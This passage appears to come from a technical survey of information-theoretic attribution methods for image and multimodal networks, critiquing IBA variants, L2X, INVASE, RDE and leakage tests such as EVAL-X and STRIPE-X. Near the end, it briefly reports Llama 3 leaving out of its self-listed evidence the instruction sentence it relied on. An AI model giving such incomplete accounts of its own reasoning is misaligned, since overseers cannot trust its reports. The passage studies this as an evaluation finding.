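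The retraining test, ROAR, was less favourable. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues removed the pixels that integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) ranked highest, and the retrained network kept its accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. InputIBA, IBA, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation all did much better, with the last two slightly ahead of the two bottleneck methods. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smooth maps had an advantage because they cover larger areas. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps, it matched Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, so the fine detail that motivated the method slightly hurt its results in this test.

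InputIBA is also slow. It took 24 seconds to produce one map for VGG-16 on a high-end graphics card, and Zhang and colleagues thought its complexity might discourage people from using it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, also put the bottleneck on the pixels, but tried to do without the Gaussian approximation. They add noise to each pixel and use a known link between information and denoising. Let $z_\gamma = \sqrt{\gamma}\,x + \varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, and let $\mathrm{mmse}(\gamma)$ be the smallest average squared error with which any denoiser could recover $x$. Then

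$$I(x; z_\gamma) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\gamma} \mathrm{mmse}(\gamma')\,d\gamma'.$$

This equation is exact and does not assume that pixels are Gaussian. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, contain such a denoiser. Chen and colleagues train one to estimate the error at each pixel and integrate the errors to produce the map. A real denoiser makes larger errors than the ideal one, so the estimate is still too high on average, but a better denoiser would improve it.

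However, mutual information appears only in the final map, not in the objective that determines the noise. Chen and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the average of $\log\gamma$, arguing that lowering the signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma$ is equivalent to lowering the information. The two fall together for a single pixel, but minimising one across many pixels can produce a different mask from minimising the other. If a pixel's values follow a standard normal distribution, the information is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\gamma)$ bits. Lowering $\gamma$ from 100 to 10 removes 1.6 bits, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 removes less than 0.01 bits. The objective rewards both changes equally, so it continues to favour extra noise on pixels that already carry almost no information.

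To evaluate the maps, Chen and colleagues started from an image of pure noise and pasted in the original pixel values, highest-scored first, until VGG-16 was 90% confident in the class. They report that their method needed less than 3% of the values on average, and every other method at least 13%. But the test closely resembles the method itself, which adds as much noise as it can to individual pixels without losing the prediction. An image with 97% of its values replaced by noise is also far from anything VGG-16 saw in training. The result shows that a few thousand values can be enough for the network to predict the class, but it is weaker evidence of which values the network used in the original photograph.

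### One mask for several layers

IBA's map depends on where one inserts the bottleneck. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) give an example in which IBA highlights a barrel at one layer of a vision transformer and the top or bottom of some wheels at later layers. They also counted how often each layer produced the best insertion and deletion scores. The counts were roughly even across layers, so one could not recommend any single layer.

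Running IBA separately at many layers and combining the maps improved the scores, but only for images that the network classified with high confidence. Hong and colleagues therefore proposed CoIBA, the comprehensive information bottleneck, which fits one mask for several layers at once. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, or token, that every layer updates. CoIBA gives each token one mask value $\lambda$ and applies it at every chosen layer:

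$$Z_l = \lambda R'_l + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon_l.$$

Here $R'_l$ is what layer $l$ computes from the noisy output of the previous bottleneck. In the standard-sized models, the bottlenecks run from layer 4 to layer 12. All channels of a token share one mask value, so an image of 14×14 patches requires about 200 values, compared with the 401,408 that IBA fits for VGG-16 or ResNet-50. With so few values, the mask is less able to produce the right answer through its own pattern.

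With $L$ bottlenecks, the natural objective is

$$\max_{\lambda}\; I(Z_L;Y) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\beta_l\, I(Z_{l-1};Z_l),$$

where $Z_0$ is the original activation $R_1$ at the first chosen layer. This would require a separate $\beta_l$ for each layer. Hong and colleagues avoid that by arguing that the first bottleneck passes at least as much information as the average bottleneck, which leaves

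$$\max_{\lambda}\; I(Z_L;Y) - \beta\, I(R_1;Z_1).$$

They estimate the second term with the same Gaussian upper bound as IBA and raise the first by lowering the cross-entropy.

Their argument for the simplification has a gap. Processing can't add information about the original activations, so $I(R_1;Z_l)$ can't exceed $I(R_1;Z_1)$. But the sum contains $I(Z_{l-1};Z_l)$, and $Z_{l-1}$ includes fresh noise, much of which the next layer may retain. If the first bottleneck passed almost pure noise and the second copied it accurately, the first term would be close to zero and the second large. Sharing the mask makes this less likely, because a token that is mostly noise at one layer is also mostly blocked at the next. The inequality that the simplification needs may well hold in practice, but it doesn't follow from the theory alone.

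According to Hong and colleagues, CoIBA guarantees that whatever it discards is unnecessary in every targeted layer. This guarantee is stronger than IBA's in one respect, because a token with a mask value of zero passes only noise at all of those layers. But the corresponding image patch may still have been necessary, since attention in a vision transformer can move information between any two tokens. Three layers have already done this before the first bottleneck at layer 4, so some of the information about the patch may by then be stored in other tokens.

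The guarantee also depends on $\beta$, as it does for IBA. Hong and colleagues list $\beta = 10$ in a table of settings but recommend $\beta = 1$ in the text. Only $\beta = 1$ makes sense for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. At that value, ViT-B still gave the right label for 98.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with only 15.2% at $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 1$, it also gave the right label for 88.8% of the images it had originally got wrong. As with IBA, a mask fitted to the correct label can't explain the network's original mistake.

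CoIBA had the best insertion and deletion scores for all ten transformers in the main comparison, which used 6,000 ImageNet images. For ViT-B, its insertion score was 62.58, against 59.06 for IBA, and its deletion score was 13.01, against 17.23 (lower is better). It still scored best on images that were difficult for the network, where combining separate IBA maps had not helped. CoIBA took 0.062 seconds per map, almost the same as IBA's 0.060.

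These scores are weaker evidence because Hong and colleagues chose CoIBA's range of layers partly by insertion and deletion scores. They also set IBA's bottleneck at layer 6 for the comparison. Any fixed layer puts IBA at a disadvantage, since they had found that the best layer varies from image to image. But people would generally use IBA with a fixed layer, so the result supports CoIBA as a practical improvement.

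Results on other tests were more mixed. On plain ViT-B, IBA located objects better, with an effective heat ratio of 0.297 against CoIBA's 0.248. CoIBA was ahead on DeiT-B, a similar transformer with a different training procedure, by 0.269 to 0.235. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds whose parts are known, CoIBA scored 89.8 overall, nine points more than IBA. Most of the gain came from a check of whether the map changes appropriately when the target class does, on which CoIBA scored 98.2 and IBA 71.7. IBA did slightly better on all four checks of whether the map includes every important part.

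Some newer work on transformers keeps information theory but drops the bottleneck. *CIGMA* (2026) uses information gain to measure the importance of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. It does this to find the heads that make a model rely on the background instead of the object.

### Replacing the label with a caption

IBA needs a class to explain, but many models don't output classes. CLIP, for example, converts an image and a text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. It learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar embeddings. Wang, Rudner and Wilson adapted IBA to such models with M2IB, the multi-modal information bottleneck, in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information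 Bottleneck Attribution* (2023).

M2IB was one of several attempts to extend IBA to new kinds of data. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) had already applied it to language models, and Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, later used it to explain the detection of faked videos. Those versions still explain a classifier's output. M2IB instead replaces the label with the embedding of the other half of the pair. For the image, the objective is

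$$\max\; I(Z_{\text{image}};E_{\text{text}}) - \beta\, I(Z_{\text{image}};X_{\text{image}}),$$

and a second bottleneck does the same for the words of the text.

Neither term can be computed exactly. For the first, Wang and colleagues assume that, given the noisy image features $Z$, the text embedding $e$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1 around the image embedding $g(Z)$. Both embeddings have length 1, so $\|e - g(Z)\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(e, g(Z))$, and the log of the probability density is

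$$-\tfrac12\|e - g(Z)\|^2 + \text{constant} = \cos(e, g(Z)) + \text{constant}.$$

Raising a lower bound on the mutual information therefore amounts to raising the cosine similarity. CLIP also uses cosine similarity to score a match, so M2IB looks for the features that preserve CLIP's score. But the exact objective depends on the assumed variance and on $\beta$, and information theory determines neither. A variance of $s^2$ would divide the cosine similarity by $s^2$, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $s^2$.

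M2IB's penalty on the input is looser than IBA's. IBA measures the mean and standard deviation of each activation, while M2IB compares the noisy features with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the layer's actual values are. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of M2IB's noise is set separately, and if it isn't 1, a location that passes only noise gets a nonzero score. At $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, each feature at such a location scores 0.32 nats. A user therefore has to look at the mask to see what M2IB discarded.

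Unlike IBA, M2IB doesn't need a label, so the user can explain a match without knowing the right answer. But M2IB can produce the forced explanations that Huang and colleagues' TIB tries to prevent.

Wang and colleagues report that M2IB outperformed gradient-based, perturbation-based and attention-based methods in their tests on four datasets of images and captions, including chest X-rays. A later comparison by a rival group partly supported this result for images but not for text.

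### Removing the noise and β

Zhu and colleagues set out to remove M2IB's randomness and its dependence on $\beta$. They called the result the Narrowing Information Bottleneck, or NIB. Where IBA and M2IB fit many mask values, NIB multiplies all the activations $z$ of a layer by one number $\lambda$ and adds noise with a mean of zero:

$$Z = \lambda z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

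At $\lambda = 1$ the bottleneck is fully open, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is closed. Zhu and colleagues score each location $i$ by how much it contributes to the information about the target $Y$ as the bottleneck opens, summed over the channels $c$:

$$a_i = \sum_c \int_0^1 \frac{\partial I(Z;Y)}{\partial Z_{ic}}\,\frac{\partial Z_{ic}}{\partial \lambda}\,d\lambda.$$

They then let the noise shrink to nothing and replace the mutual information with CLIP's cosine similarity, which can be written as a function $S$ of the activations. Without noise, $Z = \lambda z$, so the derivative of $Z_{ic}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is just $z_{ic}$. The score becomes

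$$a_i = \sum_c z_{ic}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\lambda z)}{\partial z_{ic}}\,d\lambda.$$

This is the formula for integrated gradients, with the hidden activations as the input, zero as the baseline and the cosine similarity as the output. The equivalence follows directly from Zhu and colleagues' equations, although they present NIB as a new theory of the bottleneck rather than a form of integrated gradients.

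The limit also removes the restriction on information that defines a bottleneck. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on the information about the input is the average over inputs of

$$\frac{\lambda^2\|z\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a single activation with $z = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, this is 0.5 nats at $\sigma = 1$ and 5,000 nats at $\sigma = 0.01$, and it grows without limit as the noise vanishes. The true information does too, because without noise $\lambda z$ is just a rescaled copy of $z$, and dividing by $\lambda$ recovers $z$ exactly. A bottleneck with $\lambda = 0.01$ therefore passes as much information as one with $\lambda = 1$, and only $\lambda = 0$ blocks any of it.

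Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that a smaller $\lambda$ still means less information in this limit, but it lets the two values of $\lambda$ being compared approach each other as the noise shrinks. It therefore doesn't establish the claim for two fixed values, for which both upper bounds become infinite.

NIB has the useful properties of integrated gradients. It gives the same map every time, and its scores add up to the change in cosine similarity when the activations go from zero to their original values. It can also give negative scores. In Zhu and colleagues' example picture of a dog and a cat, M2IB highlighted the cat's face when the text was about the dog, while NIB did not.

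NIB also has the usual problem of choosing a baseline value, and zero is harder to interpret in a hidden layer than at the input. An input of zeros is a black image, but nobody knows what activations of zero at the ninth layer of CLIP represent. The choice also breaks implementation invariance, an axiom that Zhu and colleagues say NIB satisfies. Take $S = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. If the hidden layer copies the input, NIB gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. If the hidden layer instead adds 1 to the first feature and the next layer subtracts it, the network computes the same function, but its hidden activations are $(2, 1)$ and NIB gives $(1, 0)$.

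### Does the Narrowing Information Bottleneck work better?

Zhu and colleagues compared NIB with seven other methods on CLIP, using three datasets. They removed the parts of the image or text with low attributions and measured how well the image and text still matched. "Drop" is how far the match falls (lower is better), and "increase" is how often it improves (higher is better). The table shows NIB and the three methods that came closest to it. RISE covers the image with many random masks and records the output, and Chefer and colleagues' method tracks relevance through a transformer's attention layers.

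| Dataset and measure | NIB | M2IB | RISE | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, image drop | **0.944** | 1.117 | 1.420 | 2.014 |
| Conceptual Captions, image increase | **42.5** | 39.3 | 28.8 | 33.65 |
| Conceptual Captions, text drop | **0.271** | 1.706 | 0.800 | 0.933 |
| Conceptual Captions, text increase | 43.95 | 37.4 | 43.95 | **45.3** |
| ImageNet, image drop | **0.901** | 1.162 | 1.001 | 1.664 |
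| ImageNet, image increase | 53.1 | 49.4 | **54.0** | 44.0 |
| ImageNet, text drop | **0.419** | 2.602 | 0.993 | 1.673 |
| ImageNet, text increase | **56.1** | 25.4 | 46.8 | 29.9 |
| Flickr8k, image drop | **1.450** | 1.473 | 3.010 | 2.621 |
| Flickr8k, image increase | **28.1** | **28.1** | 5.7 | 26.8 |
| Flickr8k, text drop | **0.456** | 2.078 | 0.891 | 1.362 |
| Flickr8k, text increase | **55.3** | 34.7 | 46.4 | 42.6 |

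NIB won nine of the twelve comparisons, tied with M2IB in one, and lost one each to RISE and the method of Chefer and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the results when they say NIB consistently outperforms existing methods. The same applies to speed, where NIB was the fastest on Conceptual Captions but the method of Chefer and colleagues was faster on the other two datasets.

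NIB's lead on images depends on the value of M2IB's $\beta$, which was about 0.1 in the main comparison. Zhu and colleagues also report M2IB's scores at $\beta = 0.01$, where its image drop was 0.874 on Conceptual Captions, 0.835 on ImageNet and 1.254 on Flickr8k, all better than NIB's scores in the table. NIB's large lead on text drop is more secure, since no value of $\beta$ that they tried brought M2IB's score below 0.93 on any dataset.

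Even without $\beta$, NIB's results depend on settings such as the layer. On ImageNet, moving from layer 9 to layer 5 improved the image drop from 0.901 to 0.791 but worsened the text drop from 0.419 to 3.496. With the best layer for each dataset, NIB's image drop would again be lower than M2IB's, though only by 0.007 on Flickr8k. So the ranking on this measure depends on which method gets more tuning.

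NIB's text results also depend on the number of steps used to approximate the integral. More steps should match the formula more closely, yet going from 5 to 20 steps raised the text drop from 0.206 to 0.470 on Conceptual Captions and from 0.377 to 0.833 on Flickr8k. So part of NIB's advantage on text at the recommended 10 steps comes from a rough approximation of the integral. Even with 20 steps, its text drop was lower than RISE's on all three datasets.

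The comparison also includes FastIG, a fast variant of integrated gradients. Its image drop on Conceptual Captions was 10.5, more than eleven times NIB's. The bottleneck theory can't explain a gap that large, because NIB is integrated gradients on a hidden layer. A more likely reason is that NIB works at the ninth layer, where each score covers a whole patch, while gradient methods like FastIG normally score individual pixels. Running ordinary integrated gradients at the ninth layer with a zero baseline would settle this, because it should reproduce NIB's scores exactly.

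## Which other attribution methods come from information theory, and how can their masks leak the answer?

IBA fits a new mask to every image, whereas L2X, INVASE and VIBI train one network to select the informative features of any input in a single pass. These three methods also train a second network to predict the answer from the selected features, and it can learn to infer the answer from which features were selected, without using their values. In one test, L2X recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. Rate-distortion explanations and IBA leave the original network unchanged, which makes this kind of leak less likely but still possible.

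### Learning to select features

L2X, short for "learning to explain", comes from Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*. Let $X_S$ be the $k$ features that a selector $\mathcal{E}$ picks from the input $X$, and $Y$ the output of the model that the user wants to explain. The ideal selector solves

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\; I(X_S; Y) \quad \text{with } S \sim \mathcal{E}(X),\ |S| = k.$$

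Solving this exactly would require the distribution of $Y$ given every possible set of $k$ features, so L2X trains two networks together:

1. The selector sees the whole input and gives each feature a weight.
2. It draws $k$ features at random according to the weights and sets the rest to zero. During training, a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the all-or-nothing choice, so that gradients can reach the selector.
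3. The predictor sees only what remains and estimates the model's output.
4. Training adjusts both networks to raise the log probability that the predictor gives to the model's output.

Maximising this log probability raises a lower bound on the mutual information, by the same argument that justifies the cross-entropy in IBA. To explain a new input, the user runs only the selector and takes the $k$ features with the largest weights.

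L2X picked ten words from each film review, and the original classifier reached the same verdict from those words alone over 90% of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who read the full text. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four of the 49 patches were enough to preserve the classifier's answer in 95.8% of cases. In both classifier tests, Chen, Song and colleagues set the other features to zero and ran the original classifier, not L2X's own predictor.

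L2X always picks the same number of features. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary from one input to the next. As *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) writes the loss, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_S)\big) + \lambda\,|S|,$$

so each extra feature has to improve the prediction by enough to justify the cost $\lambda$. The selector keeps or drops each feature at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. Training then makes a selection more likely if the predictor does well with it. A third network supplies a reference score that makes this training less noisy without changing the objective.

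*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) applies the information bottleneck directly. Its method, VIBI, uses an "explainer" to select features that contain as much information as possible about the model's decision and as little as possible about the input. An "approximator" then imitates the model's decision from those features. L2X's objective includes only the information about the decision.

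Not all of these methods need information theory. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) derives L2X's objective as a lower bound on an ordinary likelihood, without using mutual information. Nor do they all need the model being explained. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) trained VIBI on the true labels instead of the model's outputs and obtained features that were as good or better. This isn't surprising for an accurate model, whose outputs mostly match the labels. But a selector trained on labels can't explain the model's mistakes, because that is where the outputs and labels differ.

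### Rate-distortion explanations

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, train no new network. They look for the smallest set of features that keeps the existing network's output stable when everything else is random. Let $\Phi$ be the network's score, and let $\tilde{x}$ be a copy of $x$ that keeps the features in $S$ and draws the others from a reference distribution. The distortion and the rate are

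$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\tfrac12\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(\tilde{x})\big)^2\Big], \qquad R(\epsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

The names come from the theory of lossy compression, but the rate here counts features rather than bits, so the link to information theory is looser than in IBA.

Suppose both inputs to the OR model are on, and each feature outside $S$ is set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Keeping either input fixes the output at 1, so one input is enough for zero distortion. If neither is kept, the output is still 1 three times out of four, and the distortion is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = 0.125$. With a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.125 or more, the smallest set is therefore empty, implying that neither input matters. For the AND model, the distortion is 0.375 with no inputs kept, 0.25 with one and 0 with both, so a tolerance below 0.25 requires both. The result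 depends on $\epsilon$, much as IBA's depends on $\beta$.

Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in the worst case. Macdonald and colleagues report that the problem is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than NP. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any number between 0 and 1. Keeping every feature already achieves a factor of $d$, so an efficient algorithm can't guarantee much better than that. The problem may be easier for typical networks and images.

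In practice, they therefore solve a simpler problem. Their method, RDE, gives each feature a mask value $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the feature with random noise in that proportion, as IBA does in a hidden layer. It then minimises

$$D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i.$$

RDE estimates the distortion by treating the activations at each layer as Gaussian and passing their means and variances through the network. Macdonald and colleagues take their definition of relevance from a theory but call their solution a heuristic.

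They compared RDE with seven other methods, including LRP, SmoothGrad and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), on 50 images each from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and STL-10, a dataset of colour photographs. They started from random pixels, restored the original pixels in order of relevance, and measured the distortion. RDE's distortion fell fastest on MNIST. It also fell fastest at first on STL-10, but other methods did better once more of the image was restored. This test estimates the same quantity that RDE minimises, so its early lead is expected if the method works as designed. A later version, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021), extends the approach to audio and physical simulations.

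### When Shapley values measure mutual information

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that some Shapley-based scores equal mutual information in expectation. Let the payoff $v(S)$ be the log probability of the outcome given only the features in $S$, compared with its log probability given none. If these are the true conditional probabilities, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[v(S)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Y \mid X_S)}{p(Y)}\right] = I(Y; X_S).$$

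The average Shapley value of feature $i$ is then a weighted average of $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the information that $X_i$ adds about $Y$ once $X_S$ is known. The average Shapley values of all the features sum to $I(Y; X)$.

The OR model shows why "in expectation" matters. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the scores in bits are as follows.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
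|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | −0.29 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average | | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The averages add up to 0.81 bits, the entropy of the output. But the score for a single input isn't a mutual information and can be negative, because seeing that one input is off makes an output of 1 less likely. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) avoids this problem by scoring features over a whole dataset.

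The result also requires conditional removal, which averages over a removed feature's values according to how likely they are given the remaining features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes this from replacing the feature with a baseline value and from marginal removal, which averages over the feature's values regardless of the other features. Only conditional removal gives $p(Y \mid X_S)$ in general. With a baseline of zero, removing both inputs of the OR model gives an output of 0 with certainty, so the log score is infinitely bad if the true output was 1.

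Conditional removal can give high scores to features the model doesn't use. Suppose that $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$ and the model uses only $x_1$. Both features have the same mutual information with the output, so they get equal scores. These scores are correct as a measure of information, but they violate the dummy axiom, which requires $x_2$ to get zero. Similarly, if a credit model uses a customer's income but not their postcode, the postcode could still get a high score because it correlates with income. That would mislead someone checking whether the model uses postcodes.

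L2X has to meet a similar condition. Covert, Lundberg and Lee note that its information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the predictor returns $p(Y \mid X_S = x_S)$, the probability of $Y$ given the values of the selected features. The predictor isn't guaranteed to learn this, because during training it sees only the selections the selector makes.

### How the position of a pixel can give away the label

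Suppose photographs belong to class 0 or class 1 with equal probability. Every photograph has one pixel at the left edge and one at the right edge that are always the same grey, so neither carries any information about the class. The selector receives the whole photograph, classifies it, and keeps only the left pixel for class 0 or only the right pixel for class 1. The predictor receives that grey pixel with everything else blanked out, and it soon learns to predict class 0 when the pixel is on the left.

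This pair of networks satisfies L2X's objective perfectly. The predictor is always right, and the selection provides the full bit of information about the label:

$$I(Y; X_S, S) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(Y; X_{\text{left}}) = I(Y; X_{\text{right}}) = 0.$$

L2X's training measures the first quantity, which includes the choice $S$ itself. The attribution map would highlight a meaningless pixel and omit the object that the selector based its choice on. A user who reads the highlighted pixel as evidence assumes its value matters.

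A penalty on the number of features doesn't prevent this, since the leaking selection uses only one. The information bottleneck can even encourage it. A selection $Z$ can't contain more information about the label than it retains about the image, so its score satisfies

$$I(Z; Y) - \beta\, I(Z; X) \;\le\; (1 - \beta)\, I(Z; Y) \;\le\; 1 - \beta$$

for $\beta < 1$. The leaking selection retains exactly 1 bit about the image and reaches this maximum. A selection that shows the object would normally retain many more bits and score lower. The bottleneck objective asks for the shortest message from which one can predict the label, and that message is the label itself. VIBI approximates both terms, which may change the ranking in practice, but its objective doesn't rule out the leak.

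Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector trained jointly with a predictor and penalized for extra features will select at most one feature at the optimum. MNIST has 784 pixels and only ten digits, so the selector can easily encode the digit in the position of a single pixel. When the label is uncertain, the selector can use different selections to encode different label probabilities.

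A subtler leak occurs when one feature determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. A cardiac scan is informative if troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. A selector can read the troponin level and show the predictor only the appropriate scan. The predictor infers the troponin result from the type of scan, so the explanation omits troponin even though it affected every prediction. This omission is hard to notice because the selected scan, unlike the grey pixel, is real evidence.

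### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect leaks, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature is kept at random with probability ½, regardless of the image. Because the choice of features is independent of the label, the evaluator has to rely on their values. The researchers then measure EVAL-X's accuracy on the features that an attribution method selected.

REAL-X, their remedy, trains its predictor the same way and trains the selector to choose features that are useful to this predictor. The predictor can't learn a code from the selector because it is never trained on the selector's selections. For comparison, they built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the two networks jointly.

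On MNIST, a model trained on whole images reached 97.8% accuracy. For each method, they chose the setting that used the fewest features while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of that model's.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

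L2X dropped to roughly chance level, as one would expect if the pixel's position had supplied the answer. BASE-X's low score suggests that joint training, not the choice of optimiser, causes the problem.

These numbers make EVAL-X's measurement of a leak look more precise than it is. With 784 pixels, the random masks keep about 392, and almost always between 350 and 434, so the evaluator is practically never trained on a single pixel alone. L2X's selections are therefore out-of-distribution inputs for EVAL-X, which might also lower its accuracy on them. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on each subset of features and found similar results, but training a model for every subset of 784 pixels is impossible. REAL-X also has an advantage, since its predictor is trained on the same kind of random masks as the evaluator. The strongest evidence of a leak is the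 96% accuracy, because the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well.

The pattern was similar for detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, about half of which showed one. L2X's own predictor reached 75.0% accuracy, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% with the same selections. INVASE and BASE-X scored 52.3% and 51.7% under EVAL-X, and REAL-X did better than all three. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08 and L2X's was 3.57. This ranking tests plausibility, but it is still useful here because the contents of a region without medical evidence can't justify a diagnosis.

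In three artificial datasets, one feature determined which of the others produced the label. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the jointly trained methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the first dataset, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to work with random selections.

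### A definition of leakage and a stronger test

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this idea into a definition. Let $e(x)$ be the set of features that the explanation selects. The explanation leaks, or "encodes", if with positive probability

$$p\big(y \mid x_S = a,\; e(x) = S\big) \ne p\big(y \mid x_S = a\big).$$

This means that learning that the method chose these features changes the prediction, even for someone who already knows their values. In the grey-pixel example, the pixel's value leaves the probability of class 0 at ½, and learning that the method chose the left pixel raises that probability to 1. A method that always selects the same features can't leak.

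By this definition, even EVAL-X can favour a leaking explanation. Puli and colleagues give an example with three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label matches $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it matches $b$ with probability 0.9. Suppose a selector can show only one bit, and it shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. Someone who knows this rule can predict the label from that bit with 90% accuracy. The value of $a$ alone matches the label with probability only 0.7, because $a$ is irrelevant half the time.

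EVAL-X scores this selector by the log probability it assigns to the labels, which is $0.9\ln 0.7 + 0.1\ln 0.3 = -0.44$ nats. Always showing $a$ doesn't leak and scores $0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3 = -0.61$, which is worse. The highest possible score, $-0.33$, requires showing $c$ as well. EVAL-X therefore rules out leaks only if the method can show as many features as it needs, which is a serious limitation because explanations usually have to be short.

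The proposed solution, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information that the selection adds:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S; Y \mid x_S = a)\big],$$

where $E_S$ is 1 if the method selects $S$ and 0 otherwise. For the selector above, the penalty term is 0.10 nats. With $\alpha = 20$, the value that Puli and colleagues use, its score falls from $-0.44$ to about $-2.5$. An explanation that doesn't leak can never score below minus the entropy of the label, which is $-0.69$ nats for two equally likely classes. A lower score is therefore a sign of leakage, provided that the estimates are accurate.

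They tested this on images made of four patches. One patch was either blue or red, and its colour determined which of two animal patches set the label, "cat" or "dog".

| Explanation | Leaks? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right patch | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
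| Patch that best supports the predicted class | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Patch whose position signals the class | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the leaking explanations above the fixed patch, while STRIPE-X ranks all three below it. But the fixed patch shows the wrong animal whenever the colour points to the other one, and many users would find the relevant animal more helpful, even without the colour. STRIPE-X is better for detecting leaks than for measuring overall quality.

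The proof shows that for any leaking explanation and any non-leaking one, some $\alpha$ ranks them correctly, but the required value depends on the pair, so a slight leak can go undetected at $\alpha = 20$. A much larger value would magnify errors in estimating the penalty.

REAL-X failed the test when Puli and colleagues allowed it only one patch. For every image, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour. When limited to one feature on a simulated dataset, it did the equivalent for at least 80% of inputs. These results are consistent with its perfect record in the 2021 experiments, where it could select as many features as it needed. Training the predictor separately prevents the arbitrary codes that let L2X classify digits from one pixel, but an explanation can still leak by omission when its length limit is too tight.

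The same omission occurs in explanations that a language model writes. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word it relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap two adjectives. On more than 70% of the data, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence needed to identify that adjective. The STRIPE-X score was $-2.78$, well below the threshold.

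### Can IBA's masks leak too?

IBA is much less exposed to arbitrary codes because no predictor is trained on its masks. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and nothing in its training on whole photographs would lead it to treat a grey pixel on the left as a sign of class 0. RDE is protected in the same way. However, both methods give the classifier out-of-distribution inputs, a problem that L2X and INVASE avoid by training a new predictor.

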